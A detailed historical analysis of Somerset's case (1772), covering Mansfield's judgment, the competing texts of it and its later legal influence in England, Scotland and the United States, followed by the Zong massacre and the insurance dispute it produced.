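Mansfield said he had known five or six such cases to be settled by agreement, and had strongly recommended a settlement in this one from the start. When argument closed on 21 May, he set out what troubled him about each possible ruling. If colonial law was binding in England, he would have to accept consequences such as the power to kill a slave and to enslave his children. If it was not, he might be freeing 14,000 or 15,000 people at once, who might claim wages and parish relief and sue their former masters over any slight use of force.

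Mansfield estimated that the owners would lose more than £700,000, using two figures from Dunning: 14,000 people, which was probably too many, and £50 each, the value of a slave in Jamaica. James Kerr had agreed to pay only £30 for Jonathan Strong in 1767, and that was for delivery on board a ship. An owner in London who wanted the Jamaican price would have had to send the person to Jamaica, by force if necessary, and the judges had to decide whether Stewart had the right to do that. The estimate therefore assumed that owners already had the power in dispute. Mansfield did not claim that it could affect the law. If the parties insisted on a judgment, he said, they would have one, *fiat justitia, ruat coelum* (let justice be done though the heavens fall).

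Mansfield pointed out that Stewart could end the case by freeing Somerset, but Stewart had reportedly promised the planters that he would not. He also suggested, on both days of argument in May, that the merchants apply to Parliament if the question mattered so much to them. Their motion in the House of Commons failed on 25 May, four days after argument closed, through a procedural tactic that members often used to avoid controversial subjects. Van Cleve thinks the planters may not have pushed very hard, since a newspaper reported that they were certain of winning if the question went to the Twelve Judges.

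Mansfield had led people to expect that all twelve common-law judges would consider the case. London newspapers reported him saying on 21 May that it required a consultation among all twelve even if his colleagues on the King's Bench were unanimous. But in Lofft's report of the same speech, he said that he had at first intended a more solemn argument but saw no need for one if his colleagues agreed. He gave judgment on 22 June without consulting the other judges. Van Cleve believes that he did so to keep the dispute out of the other courts and, eventually, the House of Lords.

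### The judgment

The judgment is only about two hundred words long by Van Cleve's estimate. Mansfield recited the return and said that the court paid due attention to the opinion of Yorke and Talbot, and to Yorke's repetition of it as Lord Hardwicke in 1749. His reasoning then went roughly as follows:

1. The only question is whether the cause stated in the return is sufficient to justify the detention.
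2. Stewart had Somerset held so that he could be taken abroad by force and sold, which is a "high act of dominion".
3. The law of the country where a master does such a thing must allow it.
4. Slavery cannot be introduced on moral or political reasoning, and only positive law can support it.
5. English law does not allow what Stewart did.
6. Somerset must therefore be discharged.

Mansfield used "positive law" to mean a statute, or a custom so old that nobody remembers how it began. He assumed that such a custom preserved some forgotten act of lawmaking.

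### The surviving texts

Some newspapers reported that Mansfield had written his judgment down, but nobody has found the manuscript. The surviving versions are other people's notes, and they differ most over his general remarks on slavery.

People usually quote Lofft's report of the judgment. Lofft had joined Lincoln's Inn in 1770, did not become a barrister until 1775, and was a committed opponent of slavery. In his report, Mansfield calls slavery "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", then says he cannot find this case allowed or approved by the law of England.

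A longer version of Mansfield's judgment appeared in the London Evening Post and several other newspapers within days of the ruling, and the Scots Magazine printed it too. Samuel Estwick, the London agent for Barbados, reproduced it in his pamphlet against the judgment, *Considerations on the Negroe Cause Commonly So Called*, as the most authentic copy he could obtain. In this version, Mansfield says slavery is "incapable of being now introduced by Courts of Justice upon mere reasoning". He then adds, as he does not in Lofft's report, that English law had never let a master seize a slave and sell him overseas, for desertion or any other reason.

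A manuscript belonging to the barrister Serjeant Hill has a similar sentence about masters, but with "servant" instead of "slave". Lincoln's Inn's *The Decision and Legacy of Stewart vs Somerset* quotes its ending, in which slavery is so odious that "it must be construed strictly". Hill's text does not mention courts of justice. Ashhurst's notes are shorter than the others. Lincoln's Inn suggests this is probably because he was writing in longhand while Mansfield spoke. The versions also differ in their final words, where Mansfield discharges "the black" in Lofft, "the man" in the newspapers, and "James Somerset" in Hill.

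Newspapers also printed brief reports, which contradict one another about the result. The Manchester Mercury reported that every slave brought to England ought to be free, but that the owner could bring an action in trover against anyone who employed the slave. The General Evening Post at first reported only that a master could not force a slave on board a ship. Van Cleve leaves these reports out of his analysis of the judgment because of the risk of hearsay and bias.

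Historians long suspected Lofft of embellishing the judgment to suit his own views. On the web page that quotes Hill, Lincoln's Inn says Lofft presented the decision as more radical than Mansfield intended, but in its online archive it concludes from a comparison of the texts that he had not elaborated the operative part. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lofft did not invent the remarks about odiousness and positive law, which also appear in the other full versions. But he left out the sentence about what masters had never been allowed to do, and without it the general remark on slavery seems to be the whole reason for the decision.

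The legal historian James Oldham compared five versions and preferred Hill's. Lincoln's Inn describes Hill's records of the cases he witnessed as very reliable. Van Cleve replies that Hill copied this one from the notebook of a junior barrister, John Balguy, probably no earlier than 1774. Van Cleve prefers the long newspaper text, which was printed within days. He argues that Mansfield could have had it corrected if it was wrong, that nobody seems to have attacked it, and that Ashhurst's notes support it in several places. Estwick still relied on it in his second edition of 1773, although opponents such as Hargrave would have been quick to expose a false text.

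Mansfield's failure to correct the newspapers is weak evidence for their version, particularly for Van Cleve, who also argues that Mansfield deliberately left his meaning unclear. The text's early date and its agreement with Ashhurst are better reasons to prefer it. Van Cleve's best evidence comes from Harrison v Evans, which reached the House of Lords in 1767. The City of London had been fining Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, for declining offices that a statute barred them from holding. Mansfield said there that persecution for conscience could not be justified "from reason or the fitness of things; it can only stand upon positive law". The newspaper text's reference to courts of justice fits this view, since in both cases Mansfield was saying that judges could not create an oppressive rule by reasoning. The newspaper text is therefore the better choice, though not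 by a wide margin.

### Which premises the result needed

The result depended heavily on the rule that the jailer must justify the detention. Estwick argued that the common law knew nothing of this kind of slavery and that no Act of Parliament dealt with it, so Mansfield had no basis for a decision. "Where there is no law, there can be no remedy," he wrote. Wallace had made a similar point when he said that no English law prohibited slavery. This argument might defeat a claim for damages, but in habeas corpus it helps the prisoner, because if no law covers the detention, the jailer cannot justify it and the judges must let the prisoner go. Somerset's lawyers tried to show that English law made him free, but they did not have to prove this to win his release.

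The judges also had to decide what exactly needed justifying, and they took their description of it from the return. Because Stewart admitted that he meant to sell Somerset in Jamaica, his lawyers had to defend one of the most extreme powers a slave owner had. Dunning's comparison with apprentices would have been much harder to dismiss if Knowles had stated that Somerset was a runaway servant, and that Stewart was keeping him on board only until the two of them could go home to America together.

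The result also depends on the premise that the law of the place where an act is done governs it. If Virginia law could justify an imprisonment in London, Stewart would have won. The texts differ slightly on this point. In Lofft, the law of the country where the act takes place must "recognize" it, so English law might still recognise a power created in Virginia. In the newspaper version, the act must get its authority from the law of the kingdom where it is done, and Mansfield adds that no one can imprison a foreigner in England under the law of the foreigner's own country.

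English judges did give effect to some colonial transactions, and Mansfield had said in May that a contract for the sale of a slave was good in England. He treated Somerset's case differently because a dispute over a sale concerned a price, whereas this case concerned the slave himself. The distinction is fair, since a court can order a buyer to pay what he owes under foreign law without allowing anyone to use force on a third person, though it would have been little comfort to the person sold.

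The result depended on the premise that English law did not allow the removal, but Mansfield supported that premise less than any other. Yorke and Talbot had advised that a master could compel his slave to return to the plantations. Mansfield quoted their opinion respectfully, then decided the opposite without saying why they were wrong. This baffled Estwick, who complained that Mansfield had introduced the opinion as an authority and then treated it as none. Estwick tried to reconcile the opinion with the judgment by supposing that Yorke and Talbot were right about slaves as commercial property, and that Stewart had lost because he claimed Somerset as a slave instead. But Stewart had claimed him as property, since the return described slaves as goods and chattels, "saleable and sold".

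The newspaper text at least contains an argument, that the power Stewart claimed "was never in use here". This was untrue of what masters did, since the Newtons had shipped Mary Hylas to the West Indies only six years earlier. Mansfield presumably meant that no English court had approved the practice as lawful. Van Cleve reports that in a 1785 case Mansfield gave a better reason, that even a villein could not be compelled to leave England. Villeinage was the harshest bondage English law had ever recognised, and if it did not include this power, a master could hardly claim it over someone held in a form of bondage the law had never recognised.

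The positive-law premise is the most famous sentence in the case, but the court could have freed Somerset without it. The jailer had to justify the detention, English law governed, and there was no English authority for shipping a man abroad to be sold. Van Cleve speaks of a "positive law holding", but he also says that it was unnecessary to the result, which makes it a dictum by the usual definition.

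A weaker version of the claim about positive law has some merit. Dunning had asked the judges to reason by analogy from apprentices and idle labourers to Somerset, and they needed a ground for refusing. If Mansfield said that courts of justice could not now introduce slavery by mere reasoning, that was his ground and at least part of his answer to Dunning. Lofft's version goes much further than the case required, because it is a claim about what can support slavery in any country.

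Mansfield's claim that slavery needed positive law is doubtful as history. Wallace, arguing for the slave owners, had told the court that planters bought slaves in the West Indies "not because of positive law, but there being no law against it". He probably did not foresee how awkward the remark would look after Mansfield's ruling. The claim was also new in law. According to Van Cleve, none of the English slavery cases of the previous hundred years had relied on it, and judges had treated property in slaves as a common-law question about remedies such as trover.

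Even if only positive law can support slavery, Estwick could reply that Parliament had passed such a law. An Act of George II described the African trade as necessary for supplying the plantations with "a sufficient number of Negroes, at reasonable rates". Estwick argued that whatever Parliament treats as an article of trade must be property, so Stewart's right to Somerset came from statute. Lofft's text doesn't answer this. Hill's does, if slavery must be "construed strictly", because an Act about supplying Jamaica with labour would then not permit anyone to seize a man in London. The newspaper text has a similar phrase, and Van Cleve thinks Mansfield may have meant that the law must clearly authorise any treatment that only a slave could suffer.

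It is harder to say why Mansfield included a premise he did not need. He could have ruled that the common law of England forbade slavery, as Somerset's lawyers asked. Van Cleve thinks Hardwicke's reasoning in Pearne v Lisle made this difficult. If the colonies were subject to English law, a common-law ban would threaten slavery in Jamaica too. Mansfield could have avoided this problem by adopting Blackstone's view that the common law did not extend to the American colonies, but many people in England and America rejected that view, and the quarrel over colonial government was already bitter. Requiring positive law for slavery let him avoid the choice, because Jamaica could have slave laws even if England did not.

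Van Cleve also believes that Mansfield knew the premise would harm the planters in the long run, and calls the judgment a "poisoned chalice" for them, because a property right that rests only on local statutes ends at the border and a legislature can repeal those statutes. This may credit Mansfield with more foresight than the evidence supports, since much of that evidence is what he could have said but did not. A simpler explanation may be that he was applying a principle he already held. In his speech in Harrison v Evans, five years before Somerset's case, he argued that only positive law could justify a practice he found odious, and that dispute had nothing to do with slavery or the colonies.

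## A narrow holding and its reach after 1772

Mansfield freed James Somerset without saying what the ruling meant for others held as slaves in England. Most historians now accept the narrow reading of his judgment, that he decided only that a master may not take a slave out of the country by force. The broad reading, that he ended slavery in England, became popular at once and still is. Erskine May, in his *Constitutional History*, told Victorian readers that the court had found slavery in England illegal. *British Steps Towards Emancipation*, a school text from the Trinidad and Tobago Ministry of Education, says that Mansfield declared it illegal "from that date and forevermore". Marcus Rutherford describes campaigners for reparations who cite the case as proof that English law had always prohibited slavery, and argues that the judgment was much narrower than they claim.

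### The evidence for each reading

Mansfield's later statements are the best evidence for the narrow reading. In 1779 he privately told Thomas Hutchinson, the exiled governor of Massachusetts, that the judgment had not declared slaves free. He said much the same in court in 1785, in R v Inhabitants of Thames Ditton. Lincoln's Inn quotes his statement, which limits Somerset's case to the point that the master of a slave may not "by force compel him to go out of the kingdom".

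Van Cleve also argues from Mansfield's silence. Somerset's lawyers had asked the court to rule that arrival in England freed a slave, and Mansfield could have done so by adopting the views of Holt or Northington, but he mentioned neither.

James Oldham and Ruth Paley also take the narrow view. Paley (2002), in *After Somerset*, questions the belief that there was no slavery in England after June 1772 and follows the question into the 1830s. Historians who agree on the holding disagree about its importance. Van Cleve reads Paley as saying that the case had little more than moral force, whereas he thinks it changed the law in both England and the colonies. Wiecek (1974), in *Somerset*, says the case decided two points: a master could not remove a slave against the slave's will, and the slave could use habeas corpus to prevent it.

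Van Cleve names William Cotter, who defended the broad reading in *The Somerset Case and the Abolition of Slavery in England* (1994), as the prominent exception among recent historians. The judgment contains a good argument for that reading. If only positive law can support slavery, and England has no such law, then nobody in England can be a slave. Van Cleve partly agrees. He thinks chattel slavery was unlawful in England after the ruling, but that masters kept a right to service, so near slavery continued.

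Later English judges went further than Mansfield. During the War of 1812, thirty-eight slaves escaped from a British merchant's plantation in Spanish Florida and reached the Royal Navy. The merchant sued two admirals, and in Forbes v Cochrane (1824) King's Bench refused him damages. Justice Best said that slavery depended on local law and that slaves became free as soon as they got beyond its limits.

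Van Cleve objects that Cotter and others use later events to explain what Mansfield intended in 1772. That is a fair objection to a claim about his intentions, but the meaning of a precedent also depends on how later judges use it. By 1824 King's Bench was using this one much as the public had from the start. The broad reading is therefore a reasonable description of what English judges later took the law to be, even though the narrow reading is right about what Mansfield decided.

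### What a master could still do

The narrow reading leaves much undecided about slaves who stayed in England. Charlotte Howe's case resolved one question, about poor relief. A Captain Howe had brought her to England as a slave, and she later applied to the parish of Thames Ditton for relief. A parish had to support only people with a legal "settlement" there, which a servant could gain by working for a year under a contract of hiring. Howe had worked without such a contract. Mansfield ruled that she had no settlement because, as Kaufmann reports his reasoning, the legislature had never thought of slaves when it made the poor laws.

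The ruling alone does not prove that Howe was still a slave, since a free woman who had worked without a contract of hiring would also have failed. Better evidence comes from a manuscript report of the case, in which Van Cleve found that counsel on both sides accepted that she had been either a slave or in involuntary servitude in England. So thirteen years after Somerset's release, neither side was arguing that she had become free on arrival.

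Claims for wages ran into the same difficulty. In 1774 John Wilkes, sitting as a magistrate in London, discharged a Black slave and advised him to sue his master for fourteen years' pay. But in Alfred v Marquis of Fitzjames (1799), Mansfield's successor, Lord Kenyon, rejected a former slave's claim for wages because he could not prove that his master had agreed to pay any. In May 1772 Mansfield had worried that freed slaves would demand wages and parish relief, but by the end of the century he and Kenyon had made both very hard to get.

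Whether a master could sell a slave within England is less clear. Mansfield had said during the argument that a contract for the sale of a slave was good in England, but the Manchester Mercury reported him as saying in his judgment that no master had a right to sell slaves there. Van Cleve asks whether a sale would also be a "high act of dominion", Mansfield's phrase for shipping Somerset abroad, but the judgment does not settle this. In practice people went on treating slaves as property. In the 1780s someone gave Lord Sydney, a government minister, a six-year-old Black boy as a present. Mansfield thought it necessary to confirm in his will the freedom of his great-niece Dido Belle, whose mother had been a slave. He may only have been cautious, but this suggests he was not sure that his judgment had already freed her.

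Historic England's *The Slave Trade and Abolition* confirms that some masters ignored even the narrow rule and went on taking Africans abroad by force. In December 1792 a Bristol newspaper reported that a local man had sold a Black servant girl who had served him for many years for £80 in Jamaican currency and had her shipped to the island. Habeas corpus was also an unreliable remedy. Kaufmann records that John Hamlet was refused the writ in 1799 and went back to his master, a Jamaica trader. In 1812 King's Bench refused it for ten Black crewmen on a Portuguese merchant ship at Truro. The second of Wiecek's two points was therefore weaker in practice than it sounds. Even a willing judge could help only if somebody heard about the prisoner before the ship sailed, as Somerset's godparents had.

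### The Slave, Grace

The Slave, Grace (1827) decided the status of a slave who had come to England and then gone back to a colony. Grace James, a domestic slave in Antigua, came to England with her mistress, Mrs Allan, in 1822 and returned with her the following year. In 1825 a customs officer in Antigua seized her, on the theory that she had become free in England and the Allans had therefore illegally imported a free woman as a slave. The local court gave her back to Mr Allan. The Crown appealed to the High Court of Admiralty in London, where Lord Stowell also ruled for the owner.

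Stowell accepted that Mrs Allan could not have held Grace as a slave in England, but he thought this was only because English law gave a master no authority there. In his view, Grace's stay in England had not permanently changed her status, and the law of Antigua applied to her again once she returned. This was very close to the mere suspension of slavery that Serjeant Davy had warned against in 1772, although Stowell treated Grace's return as voluntary. Kaufmann says that her mistress took her back against her will. If so, nobody stopped Mrs Allan from doing what Somerset's case forbade.

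Mansfield's sentence about positive law supports Stowell's reasoning surprisingly well. If slavery exists only where local law creates it, a slave is free in London, which has no such law, but may be a slave again in Antigua, which does. A rule that permanently freed any slave who landed in England would have protected Grace better, but Mansfield had not laid one down.

### Knight v Wedderburn

Mansfield's ruling helped to start a Scottish case in which the judges went further than he had. John Wedderburn had bought Joseph Knight in Jamaica as a boy and brought him to Scotland. According to FutureLearn, Knight read about Somerset's case and claimed his freedom. Local magistrates sided with Wedderburn, but the sheriff, a more senior local judge, found for Knight. Wedderburn took the case to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, which ruled against him in 1778.

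Wedderburn claimed Knight's service for life or, failing that, the right to send him back to Jamaica. A majority of the judges held that the power Wedderburn had acquired under Jamaican law was unjust and that they could not support it in Scotland "to any extent". They ruled that Wedderburn had no right to Knight's service for any length of time and could not send him abroad without his consent.

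This disposed of John Dunning's argument for Stewart that a master could keep a slave's labour even if he lost the harsher powers. Mansfield never had to decide that question, because the return defended only an imprisonment for sale abroad. Wedderburn had asked for the service itself, so the Scottish judges had to rule on the question.

Their decision did not bind any English court, and Scots law had not always opposed bondage. Scottish coal miners were tied to their mines, and the first Act to try to free them, passed a few years before Knight's victory, described them as "in a state of slavery and bondage".

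### How the news spread

At least thirteen British newspapers covered Somerset's case, as did twenty-two of the twenty-four North American papers that the historian Patricia Bradley sampled. The historian Matthew Mason found that northern papers in America generally took more interest than southern ones, although the Boston Gazette ignored the case.

Gourlay blames abolitionists for distorting the decision, and other historians have blamed poor reporting or the sweeping arguments of Somerset's lawyers. Van Cleve thinks the reporting was mostly good and that Mansfield himself was responsible. Mansfield had spent months on the judgment, yet he stated a very general principle and did not say what happened to slaves who stayed, much as he had wanted to leave the question open at Thomas Lewis's trial. The vagueness also helped him politically, because each side could find something in the judgment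 to like and neither had much reason to appeal. This persuasively explains why the confusion lasted, but it probably overstates Mansfield's role in starting it, since newspaper readers who learned that Somerset had gone free were unlikely to ask which of his master's powers the court had left intact.

Many Black Londoners celebrated the ruling as a general victory. Within days, about two hundred people held a ball at a Westminster public house, with tickets at five shillings, and drank Mansfield's health. On 10 July, John Riddell of Bristol Wells wrote to Charles Stewart, who had claimed Somerset as his slave, to complain that his own servant Dublin had left. Dublin had told the other servants that he had a letter from "his Uncle Sommerset" saying that Mansfield had freed them. Riddell was not sure whether Dublin had any right to the clothes he took, but did not intend to look for him.

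Dublin was wrong about the holding, but this made no difference to him because his master did not think him worth pursuing. The narrow rule may be much of the reason, since an owner who could no longer lawfully threaten to send a servant to Jamaica, or collect the Jamaican price for him, had much less to gain from catching him. But masters could still get help in enforcing service. In 1781 a prison in Southwark held William Boston, "a Negro boy", for a month's hard labour for misbehaving in his mistress's service. The record does not show whether he was a slave, though a mistress would more likely have dismissed an ordinary servant.

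Enslaved people in America also heard the news. A Virginia owner advertised in 1774 that a runaway named Bacchus would probably try to board a ship for Britain because he knew of Somerset's case. The historian Charles Foy counted more than three times as many escapes by water between 1773 and 1775, and attributes the increase to the ruling. Mason accepts the numbers but thinks the link to Somerset is unclear. That seems right, since an advertisement can show that an owner suspected this motive but not how many other people had it.

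### The positive-law sentence in America

Benjamin Franklin, who was in London in 1772, thought the celebrations hypocritical. Wiecek quotes his complaint that England promoted the slave trade by law while congratulating itself for "setting free a single negro" in its courts. In the United States, Mansfield's remark about positive law mattered more than his holding because only some states had slavery. If slavery rested on local law alone, a master's rights could end at a state line.

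In 1787 the framers of the U.S. Constitution provided that a slave who escaped into another state did not become free under that state's law and had to be returned to the owner. They did not settle the status of a slave whose owner had chosen to bring him into a free state.

In 1836 the highest court of Massachusetts ruled on that question in Commonwealth v Aves. Mary Slater of New Orleans had come to Boston to visit her father, Thomas Aves, and had brought a six-year-old slave called Med. The Boston Female Anti-Slavery Society arranged a writ of habeas corpus. Aves answered that Med was Slater's slave under Louisiana law and that Slater meant to take her home. This was a better ground than Stewart's, since Stewart had admitted that he planned to sell Somerset abroad, but it still failed. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw, relying on Somerset, held that slavery was contrary to natural right and depended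 on local law, so an owner who voluntarily brought a slave into Massachusetts could neither keep her there against her will nor take her away. He excepted runaways, as the Constitution required, and gave no opinion about owners passing through to another slave state.

Shaw's decision turned Mansfield's dictum into part of a holding. It was also open to criticism, because Med was too young to say whether she wanted to stay, and Shaw decided for her that she should not go back. She died in an institution about two years later.

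Wiecek describes how slave-state judges at first shared the antislavery premises of Somerset, but later explained the case away or repudiated it. In Missouri, for example, the courts spent nearly thirty years freeing slaves whose owners had taken them to live on free soil. Dred Scott had a strong claim under those decisions, because an army surgeon had kept him in Illinois and in a northern territory where Congress had banned slavery. In 1852 Missouri's supreme court abandoned its precedents and ruled against him.

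Scott lost again in the United States Supreme Court in 1857. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress had no power to ban slavery from the territories. The Constitution, he wrote, "distinctly and expressly affirmed" the right of property in a slave. Taney found positive law for slavery in a document that covered the whole country, so he could reject the idea that slavery was only local without claiming that it was natural. Samuel Estwick had made a similar argument from Parliament's slave-trade legislation. Justice Nelson agreed that Scott should lose. He relied in part on The Slave, Grace and said that Missouri law settled Scott's status once he was back there. Justice Curtis, who had argued the slaveholder's side in Aves as a young lawyer, dissented and treated slavery as existing only under local law.

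*The Somerset Effect* (2014) compares American readings of Mansfield to the film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of one crime. *Somerset v. Steuart* (Mason and Waldstreicher, 2026) presents the ruling as having strengthened both the proslavery and the antislavery movements in the United States. The principle that slavery depended on legislation gave abolitionists an argument and slaveholders a reason to want control of the legislature.

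### Why colonial slavery survived

The ruling did not free anyone in Jamaica or Barbados. The slave codes passed by those colonies' assemblies were the kind of positive law that Mansfield said England lacked. On his reasoning, a jailer in Jamaica could have justified holding a slave by citing a local statute. A test case in London could not repeal that statute, but Parliament could. It passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, which took effect the following year. Most of the people it freed had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until that system ended in 1838.

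Van Cleve thinks Mansfield still meant to weaken colonial slavery. The positive-law sentence left slavery open to repeal and removed the support of the common law, which many people believed embodied religion and morality. It also raised doubts about whether Parliament would have to compensate owners if it abolished slavery, and it made escapes more costly to them. Spain freed British slaves who reached Florida, and Van Cleve argues that after the ruling they were also free under English law, so their owners had no legal basis for demanding them back.

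These consequences do follow from the sentence, but it is much less clear that Mansfield wanted them. He had worried aloud about the losses of owners in England, and it would be odd if he had then set out to damage a far larger investment in the Caribbean. His later statements all narrowed the decision. Van Cleve can reply that Mansfield was hiding his purpose, but then almost anything Mansfield said or left unsaid would fit the theory. Hulsebosch (2007), in *Somerset's Case at the Bar*, warns against reading "the whole history of liberation" into the opinion, and the warning applies here.

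Slaveholders' reactions partly support Van Cleve. West Indian planters and their agents attacked the judgment in print within months, and Mason agrees that they had good reason to feel threatened. But he found that most North American slaveholders expressed no such alarm, in public or in private letters. He attributes this largely to the quarrel with Britain, which shaped how they talked about slavery. He argues that Britain finally frightened them by offering freedom to slaves during the Revolutionary War.

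Evidence about the value of slaves doesn't help the theory either. Van Cleve relies on a newspaper report from May 1772 that investors were losing confidence in slave property, but the same report said that slave prices had already risen, apparently because people expected the African trade to stop until the court ruled. When Parliament abolished slavery, it paid the owners £20 million. Somerset's case may have weakened their legal claim to compensation, but they had enough political power to get it anyway.

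## The Zong case, in which mass killing was argued as a loss of insured cargo

Eleven years after freeing James Somerset, Lord Mansfield heard a dispute between the Liverpool slave traders who owned the ship Zong, led by William Gregson, and their insurers, led by Thomas Gilbert. Late in 1781, the ship's crew had thrown more than 120 captives into the sea. The owners claimed £30 for each of them, and the insurers refused to pay. Nobody in the case represented the dead, and the court had to decide only who should bear the financial loss.

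### The voyage

The Zong was a Dutch ship that a British warship captured off West Africa in early 1781. The Gregson syndicate bought it with 244 captives already on board. The captain, Luke Collingwood, was a surgeon who had never commanded a slave ship. James Kelsall was the first mate. One passenger, Robert Stubbs, had captained a slave ship decades earlier and had recently governed a British fort on the African coast.

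The ship left Accra in August with about 442 captives, and left the island of São Tomé on 6 September with about 440. It had far too few sailors. Burnard (2019), in *A New Look at the Zong Case of 1783*, calculates that it began the Atlantic crossing with 23 captives per crew member, while other ships bound for Jamaica that year averaged about nine. By late November, deaths among the crew had raised the ratio to over 34. Collingwood was ill and possibly delirious, and Kelsall had been suspended from duty after the two men quarrelled. Burnard thinks Stubbs probably commanded for part of the time, though no direct evidence supports this.

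The Zong passed Tobago around 20 November without stopping for water, and the crew found that casks had leaked. About a week later they sighted Jamaica, mistook it for Hispaniola and sailed on west. When they realised their mistake, they needed at least ten days to sail back to Jamaica against the wind and had about four days' water at full rations.

On 29 November the crew threw 54 women and children out of the cabin windows, one at a time. They threw 42 men overboard on 1 December and another 26 people some days later. Ten more captives jumped before the sailors could bind them. Kelsall recalled that a captive who spoke English told him the people chained below were murmuring about the drownings. The man begged the crew to let them live, and said they would go without food or water until they reached port.

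The Zong reached Black River in Jamaica on 22 December with 208 living captives. It still had about 420 gallons of water, nearly two gallons for each person on board.

Sources disagree on the number of dead. According to *Gregson v Gilbert*, the printed report of the case, the owners alleged that 60 captives had died of thirst, 40 had thrown themselves into the sea in a frenzy, and the crew had thrown 150 overboard. These figures cannot be right, because 250 deaths would have left only 192 survivors out of 442. The owners' lawyers probably overstated the numbers to be safe. Granville Sharp, who collected the court papers, counted 133 victims in a letter that Hoare prints. He included 122 whom the crew threw over with their hands bound, ten who jumped, and one man who caught a rope and climbed back on board unseen. Excluding that man leaves 132 deaths, the number that Burnard and the National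 Maritime Museum's *Documents relating a case in the Court of King's Bench* both give.

Even the figure of 132 leaves out many of the people who died on the voyage. About 60 captives had died before the killings began, leaving 380 alive on 29 November. The killing of 132 would have left 248, but only 208 landed, so about 40 more must have died on board in the last three weeks. This roughly matches the owners' counsel's statement in court that the crew had let forty or fifty captives die and that thirty lay dead on the ship when it arrived.

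The dates are uncertain too. Hoare dates the killings to three successive days, whereas Burnard puts the last group at least several days after the second. Collingwood died soon after reaching Jamaica, and the ship's log disappeared. Nearly everything else comes from Stubbs and Kelsall, who both had good reason to make the killings look unavoidable.

### Perils, jettison and general average

A marine insurance policy listed the causes of loss that the underwriters, who took on the risk in return for a premium, would pay for. Pearson and Richardson's *Insuring the Transatlantic Slave Trade* quotes the standard English wording, which begins with "perils of the seas" and includes fire, enemies, pirates and jettison. Perils of the seas were accidents of navigation such as shipwreck and stranding. Jettison was the deliberate throwing of cargo overboard to save the ship and everything else in it.

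An insurer would not normally pay a merchant whose own employees destroyed his goods on purpose. Jettison was an exception only in cases of necessity, when the danger was so pressing that the crew had to sacrifice part of the cargo or lose everything.

Merchants had a rule for sharing such losses, called general average, long before they had insurance. Everyone whose property a sacrifice saves must contribute to the loss in proportion to what they had at stake. If a ship worth £4,000 is carrying £6,000 of goods for three merchants, and the crew throws one merchant's £2,000 of cloth overboard in a storm, the loss is 20 per cent of the total value. The shipowner and all three merchants therefore each bear a loss of 20 per cent of what they had at stake.

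| Owner | Value at stake | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | £4,000 | £800 |
| First merchant (sugar) | £3,000 | £600 |
| Second merchant (cloth, all lost) | £2,000 | £400 |
| Third merchant (coffee) | £1,000 | £200 |
| Total | £10,000 | £2,000 |

The other three pay the second merchant £1,600 between them. He bears the remaining £400 himself, so he loses the same proportion as the people whose property survived. This also lets the captain throw overboard whatever is nearest or heaviest without ruining its owner.

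Real cases worked the same way. Dyble's *General Average, Human Jettison, and the Status of Slaves* (2022) describes the Madonna di Monte Nero, whose crew threw a large amount of cargo overboard to escape a ship they took for a corsair. The loss came to 22,745 pieces of eight, and in 1671 a court in Pisa charged each owner more than 20 per cent of his stake.

Insurers usually covered a merchant's contribution to general average. The Gregson syndicate owned both the Zong and the captives aboard, so sharing the loss among the owners would have achieved little, and the syndicate claimed directly on its policy. The printed report of the case does not use the phrase "general average", but the owners relied on the same idea, that the crew had sacrificed part of the cargo to save the rest.

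### Why drowning paid and thirst did not

Insurers did not pay for captives who died a "natural death". Pearson and Richardson trace the exclusion to the policies of fifteenth-century Catalan merchants, and it also appeared in the French maritime code of 1681. Underwriters treated slaves as perishable goods, expected to spoil to some extent on any voyage. An English insurance manual of 1781 put slaves in the same class of risk as cattle. The exclusion also gave owners a reason to keep their captives alive, since they bore the cost of disease and neglect.

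Later courts made a similar distinction between deaths that insurers had to cover and deaths that they did not. In Jones v Schmoll (1785), a Bristol ship had lost 55 captives in a revolt. The underwriters had to pay for those whom the crew shot or fatally wounded, but not for those who drowned, jumped overboard or starved themselves in despair. Tatham v Hodgson (1796) was closer to the facts of the Zong. Captives had starved because the voyage outlasted the ship's provisions, and King's Bench held that these were natural deaths even if bad weather had caused the delay.

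If a captive on the Zong died of thirst, the owners could claim nothing under their insurance policy. If the crew threw the same person overboard alive, and could show that this was necessary, the owners could claim £30. The survivors sold for an average of about £36 each, so the policy made it profitable to drown captives who were likely to die before they could be sold or to sell for very little, but not healthy captives who were likely to reach the market.

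Hoare recounts that on 29 November the captain, Collingwood, told his officers that the owners would bear the loss if the sick died naturally, but the underwriters would bear it if the crew threw them into the sea on a good enough pretext. He added that drowning them would be less cruel than letting them linger. Collingwood also had his own money at stake, because he earned a percentage of the cargo's value. Insured captives who drowned would still count towards that value, while those who died of illness would not.

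This is a plausible motive, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Hoare's account, Collingwood chose mainly the sick, whereas Kelsall swore that all 380 captives were in good health on 29 November and that the crew chose without regard to sickness. Kelsall may have been defending himself against the charge of fraud, though describing the dead as healthy also made the killings harder to excuse. Burnard accepts Kelsall's account but thinks the first killings still look like insurance fraud, because women and children sold for less than men and the Jamaican market was crowded.

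This theory explains the killing of the 42 men less well, because strong men sold for the highest prices. Burnard suggests that by 1 December the crew were afraid of them. The men knew what had happened to the women and children, they had very little water, and only about a dozen Europeans were on board. Burnard finds no good explanation for the killing of the last group, since by then rain had fallen and the danger had eased.

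### The verdict of March 1783

Mansfield tried the case with a jury at the Guildhall in London on 6 March 1783. Stubbs was the only eyewitness to the killings who testified. He said there had been "an absolute Necessity" for them and that the captain had done right. The jury found for the owners and awarded them £3,660.

The jury's award comes to exactly £30 for each of the 122 people whom the crew threw overboard. The jury apparently awarded nothing for the ten who jumped, as one would expect if they counted as suicides, although they jumped only because the crew was about to drown them.

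### The hearing in May

The insurers asked the Court of King's Bench to set the verdict aside and order a new trial. Mansfield heard the motion on 21 and 22 May with Justices Edward Willes and Francis Buller. In March, Olaudah Equiano had told Sharp about the killings, and Sharp brought a shorthand writer to the hearing. The minutes are much fuller than the printed report and include remarks about the captives' humanity that the report leaves out.

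Three barristers, Davenport, Pigot and Heywood, argued for the insurers. Their first point was that only "the last necessity" could justify the killings, and the crew had not reached it. When the crew threw the first captives overboard, the ship still had three large casks of good water and two and a half of sour water, so they feared a shortage but did not yet have one. Rain then supplied enough water for another eleven days, but the crew still killed more people.

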